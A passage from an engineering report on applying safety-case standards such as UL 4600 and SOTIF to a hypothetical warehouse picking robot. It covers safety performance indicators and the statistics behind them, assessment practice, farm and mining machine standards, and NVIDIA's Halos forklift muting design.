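| Rewrite | Pedestrians, light mobility, emergency responders | Pickers, cleaners, visitors, firefighters |
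| Rewrite | Roads | Floors, shelving, doors, chargers |
| Rewrite | Vehicle handling | Braking with the arm extended, tipping |
| Rewrite | Occupants getting out | Freeing a person the robot has trapped |
| Add | Held objects | What if the load leaks, shifts or blocks a camera? |
| Add | Tools | Does a new set of fingers change the contact pressure? |
| Add | Contact | How does the robot tell intended contact from the other kind? |
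| Add | Task instructions | Can any wording of an order start a task that nobody approved? |

The row on occupants shows why rewriting a requirement is better than deleting it. According to UL, the second edition added a requirement that an authorised operator or occupant can get out safely on demand. For a picker, this can be rewritten to cover a worker with a trapped hand, who also needs a way to get free that doesn't depend on the software. A team might otherwise mark the requirement as not applicable because nobody rides on a picker.

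UL describes its prompt lists as non-exhaustive and expects teams to extend them. The team should grade the prompts it adds on the same scale as the originals. Otherwise, when a deadline approaches, it will first drop the added prompts about held objects and contact, which matter most for a robot with an arm.

### A short argument for the invented fleet

Suppose the team has excluded heavy, smooth cartons, so that the force cap works on every pick. Its top claim is that the 20 robots are acceptably safe for moving approved cartons in aisles 1 to 12 among trained adult staff. "Acceptably safe" includes a limit of one lost-time injury per million robot-hours. Four sub-claims support the top claim.

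| Sub-claim | Why it should hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Base:* the base stops before it reaches a person | The scanner's field exceeds the separation distance at every permitted speed | Stopping tests with the heaviest load, the scanner's integrity level, walking speeds measured on site |
| *Gripper:* a closing gripper cannot injure a hand | The cap keeps contact below the limits, and no approved carton needs more force | Force measurements on a dummy hand, the cap's integrity level, friction tests on cartons |
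| *Rate:* all hazardous behaviours together occur at most once per 5,000 robot-hours | The team has dealt with the known triggers, and unknown ones are rare enough | Rig tests, 15,000 robot-hours without a hazardous behaviour |
| *Conditions:* the robots stay within their operational design domain | Software rejects other orders, and the integrator reviews every change on site | Software tests, door records, change records |

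The team also has to show that the sub-claims together establish the top claim. One way to check is to assign each entry in the hazard list to a sub-claim. Tipping, for example, comes under the rate claim. If a hazard fits under none of the sub-claims, the argument has a gap.

Suppose a technician replaces the worn finger pads with narrower ones that hold small cartons better. The gripper still presses with at most 140 N, but the contact area falls from 4 cm² to 1 cm², so the maximum pressure rises from 35 to 140 N/cm². If the pressure limit is 100 N/cm², this defeats the gripper claim. The problem does not appear in the logs, because the force readings are the same and the software has not changed. To repair the claim, the team has to restrict it to named types of pad and measure pressure as well as force after every change.

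### Two reviews with different purposes

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial 2021 guide by a principal contributor to the standard, describes two reviews of a safety case. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team examine the technical substance. An independent assessor then mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable. In an interview with Mobility Engineering, Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, encouraged companies to use an outside firm instead of their own staff for the independent assessment.

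Under this division, an independent assessor could trace the gripper claim to its force measurements, find every document in order and never notice that nobody had measured pressure. The engineers who chose the test are best placed to notice the omission. A robot company should therefore ask its assessor to challenge a few claims in depth, even though an audit of completeness might not require it.

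The assessment report describes how far the safety case meets UL 4600 but does not include the contents of the case. A warehouse owner who receives only the report can't check whether the assumptions fit the building, so the purchase contract should give the owner access to the claims, assumptions and thresholds that concern the site.

Public examples are hard to find because a company need not announce that it conforms, so a robot maker could have a full assessment that no outsider knows about. Uber's self-driving unit put its safety case framework into the public domain in 2019, and *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) also covers automated driving. For off-road machines, Fratrik and Nneji presented UL 4600 to a US partnership on mine automation in October 2020, but their slides explain the method and don't assess a mining machine. The published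 case for SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake, is more detailed, but it follows AMLAS and covers only a learned component.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the team has reason to doubt the claim. Ordinary performance measures aren't tied to safety claims. For example, how smoothly a car takes corners matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes, and picks per hour measure a warehouse's output.

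Some measurements are useful for both operations and safety. A manager will count jams because they slow the robots down. Jams also lead people to reach into the bins, so the jam rate is an SPI if the safety case assumes that people seldom do this.

Fratrik and Nneji use SPIs to check whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the case are true and whether field data look as expected. The invented fleet could start with these six:

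| Kind | Measurement | Threshold | Claim in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Lost-time injuries | 1 | Top claim |
| Outcome | Hazardous behaviours | 5 in a month | Rate |
| Near miss | Robot passes within 10 cm of a person, or starts to close on a hand | 23 in a month | Rate |
| Near miss | Arm leaves its slow, planned path after a protective stop | 1 | Rate |
| Assumption | Share of operating time with someone within reach | 12% in a month | Rate |
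| Assumption | Stopping distance in a test at the start of each shift | 0.60 m | Base |

A single injury would not prove the top claim false, because even at the tolerated rate the fleet has a 7.7% chance of at least one injury each year. But an injury is serious enough to investigate without waiting for a statistical pattern.

The team uses the indicator for people within reach to check the 10% share assumed in calculating the rate claim. If the share rose to 20%, the tolerated rate would halve, and the team would need 30,000 hours of failure-free testing instead of 15,000.

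### What a monthly count can detect

The fleet works about 6,670 hours a month, so at the tolerated rate it averages m = 1.33 hazardous behaviours. If they occur independently, the chance of five or more in a month is

P(N ≥ 5) = 1 − e^(−m) (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24) ≈ 1.2%

An alarm set at five would therefore sound by mistake about once in seven years, which is tolerable. But if the true rate doubled, m would be 2.67 and the alarm would sound in only about 13% of months. It would take nearly eight months on average to sound, and in that time the fleet would produce about 20 hazardous behaviours, compared with 10 at the original rate.

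Lowering the alarm threshold to three would detect the doubled rate in half of all months, but it would also cause false alarms in 15% of months, or nearly twice a year. Counting over a longer period works better, although the warning comes later.

| Counting period | Average at the tolerated rate | Alarm at | False alarm | Detects a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 1.33 | 5 | 1.2% | 13% |
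| Quarter | 4 | 10 | 0.8% | 28% |
| Year | 16 | 26 | 1.3% | 88% |

These figures assume that staff report every hazardous behaviour. If they report only half, the team will see the count it expects at the tolerated rate even when the true rate is twice as high.

A site with three robots is much worse off. It would average 2.4 hazardous behaviours a year at the tolerated rate, and an alarm triggered by seven in a year would detect a doubled rate only 21% of the time. Such a site can't use its own count of hazardous behaviours to show that the robots are still safe enough.

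The larger fleet can usefully monitor near misses. If one near miss in ten turns into hazardous behaviour, the tolerated rate corresponds to about 13 near misses a month. An alarm set at 23 would go off by chance in about 1% of months at that rate, and in nearly 80% of months if the rate doubled. The team should also worry about a sudden drop. A site that normally reports 13 near misses a month would report fewer than five by chance in only about 0.3% of months, so a count that low may mean staff have stopped filling in the form.

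With three robots, even near misses average only two a month, so a small site should concentrate on quantities it can measure every shift. Suppose repeated stopping tests vary with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Twenty tests then give the average to within about 1 cm, so within a month the site can detect a worn brake that adds 4 cm to the stopping distance, without waiting for someone to be hit. The scanner can also record how often people are within reach during all 1,000 monthly robot-hours. To find triggers that nobody has thought of, which neither measurement can reveal, small sites have to pool their reports of hazardous behaviours and near misses through the robot maker.

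More indicators also mean more false alarms. If a team monitors 100 SPIs, each with a 1% monthly chance of a false alarm, it should expect an average of one false alarm a month. The team needs to decide in advance who investigates alarms, or people will learn to ignore them.

### Keeping the case true

Koopman and Widen explain that UL 4600 requires SPIs and field feedback because a developer may release a machine with many remaining hazards, each too rare to have appeared in testing. ISO 21448 also allows for improvement after release, but it is based on the presumption that the machine has no unreasonable risk when it enters service. UL 4600 makes more allowance for this being wrong.

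Feedback alone reduces such a "heavy tail" of rare hazards very slowly. Suppose the picker has 1,000 undiscovered triggers and each causes hazardous behaviour once in 10 million robot-hours. Together they cause it once in 10,000 robot-hours, or eight times a year for the fleet. Even if the team permanently fixes every trigger that appears, it removes only about eight of the 1,000 in the first year, so measures such as the force cap remain essential.

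When an SPI crosses its threshold, the team should restrict the robots first and then look for the cause. Fratrik and Nneji point out that the cause may be in testing, operations, procedures or training data. Suppose the share of time that someone is within a robot's reach rises from 10% to 18% because a new type of carton keeps jamming. Retraining the policy to recognise hands would not stop the jams. The team could go back to the old carton, or have the robots leave the aisle while someone clears a jam. Raising the threshold to 20% would stop the alert but leave the rate claim unsupported, because at 18% the tolerated rate is one hazardous behaviour per 9,000 hours.

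A new policy version, gripper, site or type of glove also requires a review of every claim that depends on what changed. A table linking each claim to its assumptions makes this manageable. The standard changes too, but the 2021 guide says a company may keep using an older edition for a reasonable transition period and still claim conformance.

### Koopman's case for constraints

Koopman now thinks safety engineers need a broader definition of safety. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) compares the car industry's usual definition, absence of unreasonable risk, to calling food non-toxic. People want edible food, which is a higher standard.

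He and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a machine must satisfy, usually including a limit on total risk. They imagine an automated fleet that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, a result many people would reject. They would also drop the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, because an autonomous machine has no driver to notice when it has left that environment.

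In one of their examples, a robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It then lost track of her and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. The warehouse picking robot has a program that moves the arm slowly to a standard pose after a protective stop. If the gripper still holds someone's fingers, that program could drag the person along. The team therefore needs a rule that the arm stays still after a stop until a sensor or a person confirms that nobody is caught.

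Koopman's book *Embodied AI Safety* (2025) extends his argument from cars to other machines that use AI to act on the physical world. In *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, an Embedded podcast interview about the book, he says defect-free code can still carry out dangerous requirements. His example is a rental scooter that brakes hard while someone is riding it. He supposes the software locks the brake when a payment fails, and nobody wrote a requirement to check whether the scooter was moving. In SOTIF terms, this is an insufficiency of specification, and testers who checked only the written requirements would miss it.

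He also proposes judging a machine's behaviour case by case against what a competent and careful person would have done. This conflicts with relying on an injury rate alone. A careful human picker would not close a hand hard on a colleague's fingers because the colleague wore brown gloves, so the robot's behaviour in the glove accident would fail this test even if the fleet met its injury criterion. The test works less well for jobs that no person does, such as coordinating 20 robots through one network. Robot makers can use the test to add constraints on particular behaviours while keeping the injury rate as a separate limit.

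Koopman is equally critical of plans that rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes. People stop paying attention to automation that is nearly always right, and then take the blame when it fails. A safety case has the same weakness if its main protection against hand injuries is telling staff to keep their hands out of the bins.

### UL 4600 as regulation

A voluntary standard can let developers define "safe", but a regulator needs different assessors to reach the same verdict on the same machine. A May 2025 post in Koopman's newsletter, *Autonomous System Safety*, discussed making UL 4600 "objective and repeatable" for regulatory use. This is difficult when one company may accept an injury rate ten times higher than another's and both can present a well-formed safety case.

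Regulators have not solved this for cars either. The draft UN driving rules contain no objective, quantitative performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley. One draft rule requires that the system's driving not cause a collision, but assessors must still decide what counts as causing one.

For robots, a regulator could begin with items that two assessors would probably judge alike: whether every mandatory prompt has an answer, whether each assumption has an SPI, and whether the company acted when a threshold was crossed. It could also require an assessor from outside the company. But a company can meet all of these requirements with loose thresholds, so someone still has to decide how much risk to tolerate. Koopman also wants the law to hold manufacturers to the duty of care that a human in the machine's place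 would owe. He argues that a product defect lawsuit costs too much to bring over a single accident, so companies have little to fear from one. Liability for breaching a duty of care could give manufacturers a reason to set stricter thresholds than an assessor would demand.

### Confirmation bias and cost

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA and is a prominent critic of safety cases, warns that people arguing that a machine is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. A well-known example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. The aircraft type had a safety case, but in 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious dangers.

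UL 4600 offers some protection because its prompts include questions that a team might not have chosen to ask. Koopman told Embedded that he learned the value of checklists as a submarine officer, when two people separately checked hundreds of valves and openings before the first dive. He added that a checklist does not replace thinking. Answering "Is the training data adequate?" takes more judgment than checking whether a valve is shut, so a team can be tempted to give the answer it hopes for.

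SPIs are the better reply, because a count of near misses can show that a claim is wrong even when the people who wrote it believe it. This works only if the team sets the thresholds before it sees the data, and the statistics above show that the check is weak for a small fleet. A company should therefore also assign one engineer to look for conditions that defeat claims, as the narrower finger pads did, and keep a record of each attempt. If no challenge has ever changed the case, the reviewers probably haven't tried hard enough.

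Cost is a more serious problem for small companies. Suppose a safety case takes 3,000 hours at £80 an hour, or £240,000. That adds £240 to the price of each robot if the maker sells 1,000, but £12,000 if it sells 20.

Defenders of UL 4600 can reply that much of the expense is optional. Anyone can read the third edition online for free, as Koopman noted in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood* (2025), a mailing-list discussion. A company doesn't have to follow ISO 26262 or IEC 61508 if it can cover the same issues another way. It also pays no fee to claim conformance and can use an employee as the assessor.

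Some of these savings make the bias worse. A ten-person company that appoints its own assessor will probably choose someone who knows the designers and wants the product to succeed. Asking a chatbot to draft the case has a similar drawback. Koopman warns that people who edit a machine's first draft tend to keep its line of argument, even if its starting point was wrong.

Sharing the work is a safer way to save money. If the robot maker spends 2,500 hours on a common case for ten sites and each integrator adds 500 hours for its own building, the work comes to 750 hours per site, instead of 3,000 if each site built its case alone. The companies can spend part of the saving on an outside assessor. A simpler robot also needs a shorter case, so a small company may do better to lower the robot's speed and gripping force than to write hundreds of pages defending a faster, stronger machine.

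## Comparing the method with practice in warehouse vehicles and farm machines

Makers of driverless warehouse vehicles keep their safety arguments short by building the machine around a simple protective stop. Farm machines, like the invented picker, drive without lanes or traffic law, but they work among plants that a simple stop can't distinguish from people. Engineers in both industries already take several steps of the adapted method under other names.

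### Protective fields and zones in the warehouse

ISO 3691-4 sets safety requirements for driverless industrial trucks and the sites where they run. In the United States, the R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots, with Part 1 for the manufacturer and Part 2 for the integrator. In that series, a bare platform is Type A, a platform with an attachment such as a conveyor is Type B, and a platform with an arm, such as the hypothetical picker, is Type C. UL 3100 treats the vehicle as a product and, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Introducing the Standard for Safety for Automated Mobile Platforms (AMPs)*, covers fire, electric shock, batteries, pinch points, object detection and functional safety.

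ISO 3691-4 requires the function that detects people to reach PL d. Makers usually achieve this with a certified laser scanner, which works in four steps:

1. The scanner sweeps an infrared beam through a horizontal plane and measures the distance to whatever reflects it.
2. It compares the distances with a stored outline around the vehicle, called the protective field.
3. If anything is inside the outline, the scanner switches off its safety outputs and the vehicle brakes.
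4. When the vehicle speeds up, wheel sensors select a longer field.

Testers check the function with two cylinders that stand in for a person. One lies across the path and is 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long. The other stands upright and is 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm tall.

Nothing in this chain has to recognise objects, so the vehicle stops for a carton as it does for a shin. A learned planner can still choose the route, and the safety case doesn't need to include the planner's error rate. The remaining insufficiencies are mostly geometric, such as an arm reaching in above the scanner's plane, and an engineer can look for them by measuring.

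Where the vehicle's protective field can't protect people well enough, ISO 3691-4 relies on zones. A normal operating zone has at least 0.5 m of clearance beside the vehicle's path. With less clearance, someone could be crushed against a shelf, so the site must mark the area as a hazard zone and the vehicle must generally slow to 0.3 m/s. Other zones are fenced off or open only to authorised people. The zones form a simple operational design domain that the site owner can draw on a floor plan.

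This approach makes the base slower. Suppose the invented base follows a 60 m route at 1.5 m/s, which takes 40 seconds. If 10 m of the route is a hazard zone with a limit of 0.3 m/s, the trip takes 67 seconds. The field also limits speed, because it has to cover at least the stopping distance. With the reaction time and braking used earlier, that distance is 0.86 m at 1.5 m/s and 2.85 m at 3 m/s. If the base approaches a turn with a shelf 0.5 m ahead, it has to slow to about 1.1 m/s, or the field will reach the shelf and the base will stop.

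The approach doesn't work for a gripper, because a gripper has to close on the carton. UL 3100 explicitly covers product picking with gripping or suction attachments, but UL Standards & Engagement describes its detection requirement as concerning people and objects in the travel path. A picker could meet that requirement and still grip a brown glove instead of a carton.

### ISO 18497 and a field full of obstacles

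A tractor fitted with a warehouse scanner would stop for tall weeds. To keep working, it has to distinguish a person from the crop, so its safety function, unlike the warehouse vehicle's, depends on recognition.

ISO 18497 is the main standard for automated farm machinery. The 2024 edition has four parts:

- Part 1 gives design principles for matters such as operator presence, start-up, alarms and faults.
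- Part 2 covers obstacle protection, including the operational limits of the perception system.
- Part 3 covers autonomous operating zones.
- Part 4 covers verification and validation. Its annexes describe the physical properties of people and objects, environmental influences, test objects and example procedures.

The introduction to Part 1 of ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) explains that the series doesn't use the six levels of driving automation familiar from cars because farm machines and their functions vary too much for a level to determine what protection is necessary. The series therefore states general principles and calls for more specific standards for individual machines. The final draft of Part 2 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but excludes forestry and public roads. The annexes in Part 4 are informative, so the test procedures are optional examples.

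*Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) compares test protocols developed in two countries. Both use the standard obstacle from ISO 18497, which represents a seated person. In Japan, testers place obstacles in a warning zone and a hazard zone in front of and behind a tractor. The tractor has to warn people nearby and stop without contact. Testing whether it detects someone before it starts moving is optional. This is odd, because people approach tractors that are standing still, and the picker's restarts show how dangerous it can be when a machine starts moving.

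The French protocols go further. One repeats the obstacle test in a chamber filled with fog or rain, after a first run without the obstacle that should expose a system that reacts only to the weather. Another has the robot follow a route that crosses the edge of an irregular field, to see whether it stays inside. The last uses a heated child dummy, standing or lying in the field or between orchard rows. Piovaccari and colleagues consider both sets of protocols good starting points, but note that no internationally recognised certification exists.

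In SOTIF terms, fog, rain and a child lying down are candidate triggering conditions, and the tests say little about how often a machine would fail in them. If a robot stops for the dummy in all of 30 runs, that rules out only a miss probability above about 10%, at 95% confidence. Several other conditions in a field could also defeat the sensors:

- *Crops* can hide most of a person lying between the rows. A thermal camera may find the heated dummy on a cool morning but not on a hot afternoon, when the soil is almost as warm as skin.
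- *Dust* from dry soil reflects laser light. If the software treats the cloud as an obstacle, the tractor stops constantly. If the software filters the cloud out, it may also remove the person behind it. Neither protocol, as Piovaccari and colleagues describe them, includes a dust test.
- *Terrain* tilts the sensors. If a scanner sits 0.5 m above the ground and the tractor's nose dips by 5°, the beam hits the soil 5.7 m ahead. If the nose rises by 5°, the beam is 1.37 m high at a distance of 10 m and passes over most seven-year-olds.

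### California's dispute over driverless tractors

California has avoided the recognition problem by requiring a driver. A rule from the 1970s requires self-propelled farm equipment in motion to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The tractor maker Monarch asked the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board for an exception. The board refused in 2022 by four votes to three, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor’s Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied*.

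Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban* reports that the workplace safety agency Cal/OSHA dropped its opposition in August 2024 and that the board then set up an advisory committee. A Cal/OSHA memo now allows driverless machines if no workers are in the danger zone, which in practice limits them to empty fields.

Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA’s plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* describes four options that staff presented in 2025. Each option, like the memo, affects a different part of the risk calculation used for the acceptance criterion.

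| Approach | What it mainly controls |
|---|---|
| Current memo: no workers in the danger zone | Exposure |
| Only light, low-powered, slow machines among people | Severity, and the chance of getting away |
| Safety driver or nearby observer during testing | Whether somebody stops the machine in time |
| State approval of each machine, with reports of accidents and near misses | Rate of hazardous behaviour, if assessors ask for evidence of it |
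| No new rule, with exemptions case by case | Whatever the exemption requires |

The memo and the first two options can reduce risk even if nobody has assessed the machine's perception. Approval of each machine is the only new rule that would require something like a SOTIF argument, and it drew some of the sharpest criticism. Farm groups said the agency lacked the staff and would delay every machine. They also argued that keeping people on tractors exposes them to other risks, including rollovers and pesticides. Coryell (2026), in *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County’s vineyards*, gives the example of autonomous machines that fight vine disease with ultraviolet lamps instead of spray.

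The committee found almost no injury data that could settle the argument, because accident reports don't distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones. A union representative on the committee asked for more information on incidents and near misses. In *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*, a presentation to the committee, farm-safety professor Shutske argues that hours without an injury are only a start, and that developers should also record what the machine encountered and how its safety functions responded. He suggests pooling these records anonymously by task and sensor type, such as laser scanners on tractors that till soil.

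A small calculation supports him. Suppose one tractor runs for 10,000 hours in empty fields and meets 5 people, while another runs for 500 hours near a packing shed and meets 200. If both stop every time, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, a miss probability above 45% for the first tractor and above 1.5% for the second, so the shorter record is much better evidence about detecting people.

The dispute remained open in early October 2026. Coryell reports that state code still required human direction at the end of August. AG Information Network of the West's *Farm Bureau Weighs In as California Legislative Session Ends* (2026) describes autonomous equipment as "unfinished business" at the end of the legislative session. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists a first stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment, to be held online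 on 1 December 2026.

### SOTIF for mining vehicles

Mining has the most direct precedent for borrowing ISO 21448. The SAE conference paper *Ensuring Functional Safety and SOTIF for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles* (Kumar and Bagalwadi, 2025) combines the standard with functional safety for autonomous haulage in mines. The paper uses ISO 19014 and IEC 61508 for failures, and an adapted ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies and human misuse.

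Kumar and Bagalwadi borrowed the car standard because off-highway vehicles had no SOTIF standard of their own, a gap that the draft for earth-moving machinery may now fill. Their method breaks each hazardous event into the steps by which it arises and leads to harm, so engineers can design a test for each step. Kumar and Bagalwadi then calculate the probability of harm and compare it with an acceptance criterion. This sequence is close to the one proposed for the warehouse picker.

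The paper's abstract mentions no operating hours, incidents or field trials. It therefore supports the view that engineers can organise a SOTIF analysis for a machine that isn't a road vehicle, but doesn't show that the analysis finds the important hazards. Part of the problem is also easier in mines. Shutske lists slow, controlled trials and tightly defined operating spaces among the practices that farming could learn from mining and construction, but warehouse operators who want people and robots in the same aisle can adopt only some of these practices.

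### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics on 22 June 2026 at the Automate trade show in Chicago. It combines computing hardware, an operating system, safety applications and an inspection service. NVIDIA presents it as an extension of its automotive safety work and says the two product lines share development processes and tools. For robots, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 take the place of ISO 26262.

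The example that matters most here is loading trailers with a driverless forklift. A trailer leaves little room beside the forklift, so the onboard sensors can mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles and slow the forklift to a crawl or stop it. NVIDIA's answer is muting, which means switching off the onboard protective function for a time. Fixed cameras and AI decide when that is allowed:

1. Software detects and tracks people and forklifts in the camera images. It reports events, such as a person entering the loading area or the forklift crossing a line at the trailer's entrance.
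2. A second program combines reports from several cameras. It passes on only those with high confidence and discards any that arrive too late.
3. A decision program on a separate safety processor mutes the forklift's protection if the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty. It restores protection when a worker enters.
4. A monitor checks the images for anything that could make the AI unreliable, such as dim light, steam or a blocked camera. If it raises an alarm, the decision program restores the onboard protection until conditions recover.

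The fallback is well chosen because, if the cameras become unreliable, the forklift returns to using a scanner that stops it for everything. This slows work at the site but does not reduce protection. The monitor also looks for triggering conditions while every part is working, which ordinary functional safety does not do.

But the design reverses the warehouse arrangement, which kept learned software out of the safety function. While the onboard function is off, the worker's protection depends on a learned detector. That probably puts the detector at usage level A1 in ISO/IEC TR 5469, where AI makes decisions within a safety-related system. Even on highly reliable hardware, the decision program can't react to a worker whom the cameras missed. If workers walk into the area 9,000 times a year during muting, a detector that catches 99.9% of these entries misses nine. The monitor may not help,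 because it can classify a well-lit image as normal even when the detector has missed someone.

Filtering out low-confidence and late reports prevents false alarms, but one of those reports could be the only sign that someone has walked in. An integrator should therefore restore protection when a report is late or doubtful. NVIDIA says its customers can change this logic, and the monitor also checks for lost connections.

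The longer the system takes to restore protection, the farther out the cameras have to cover. Suppose it takes 0.5 s, and the forklift moves at 1.5 m/s with the same reaction time and braking as the invented base. Before the forklift stops, it travels 1.6 m, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.3 m. The monitored area would have to extend at least 3.9 m from the forklift, before any allowance for measurement error.

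Most of the evidence for Halos comes from NVIDIA. The company says that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation, successfully inspected the trailer-loading safety concept. It also says the approach reduces false stops and raises throughput, but gives no figures. Inspecting a concept can find flaws in its logic but doesn't measure how often the cameras miss someone at a busy dock. The software package in NVIDIA's *Halos Outside In Compose* supports end-to-end testing in simulation without physical hardware, so integrators will still need trials at a real dock.

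NVIDIA also says that outside assessments confirm compliance for both cars and robots. But Robotics 24/7's launch report, *Automate 2026* (2026), says that TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the robot platform for certification readiness, and that TÜV SÜD's certificate for the operating software was for ISO 26262, the car standard. The software was in early access. Agility, the first company to adopt the platform, plans to use it to detect people near its humanoid robot Digit and will go through NVIDIA's inspection lab before seeking third-party certification.

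NVIDIA names ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the planned TS 22440 for AI. It doesn't mention SOTIF, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600 in its account of the robot route. A customer who follows that route would have a good basis for reliable hardware and some guidance on AI, but would still have to organise the search for triggering conditions and set an acceptance criterion.

### Precedents for each step

The table compares these practices with the steps of the adapted method. "None" means that the standards and publications discussed above describe no such step.

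| Step | Warehouse vehicles | Farm machines | Mining paper | Halos trailer loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults from insufficiencies | Partial: zones cover gaps in the field | Partial: limits of perception | Yes | Partial: monitor for unfamiliar images |
| Define where and how the machine may operate | Zones and speed limits | Operating zones | Only in outline | Loading area and trailer entrance |
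| Find triggering conditions | Few, mostly geometric | Fog, rain, body position | Yes, as a method | Poor light, steam, blocked cameras |
| Set a tolerated rate of harm | None | None | Yes, as a method | None |
| Bound the motion | Protective field | Warning and hazard zones | None | Onboard stop, muted at times |
| Assure the learned component | Avoided | None | None | Partial: TR 5469 |
| Validate | Test cylinders | Standard obstacle, child dummy | Test strategy, no field data | Simulation, no field figures |
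| Monitor claims after release | None | Proposed in California | None | Event log, no published thresholds |
| Control what a gripper closes on | None | None | None | None |

None of the four practices offers a precedent for manipulation, because they all treat contact with a person or an obstacle as something to prevent. Testers can therefore put an obstacle in the machine's way and see whether it stops. A comparable standard test for the picker would have to present cartons and hands in the same bin and require the gripper to close on the cartons but not the hands.
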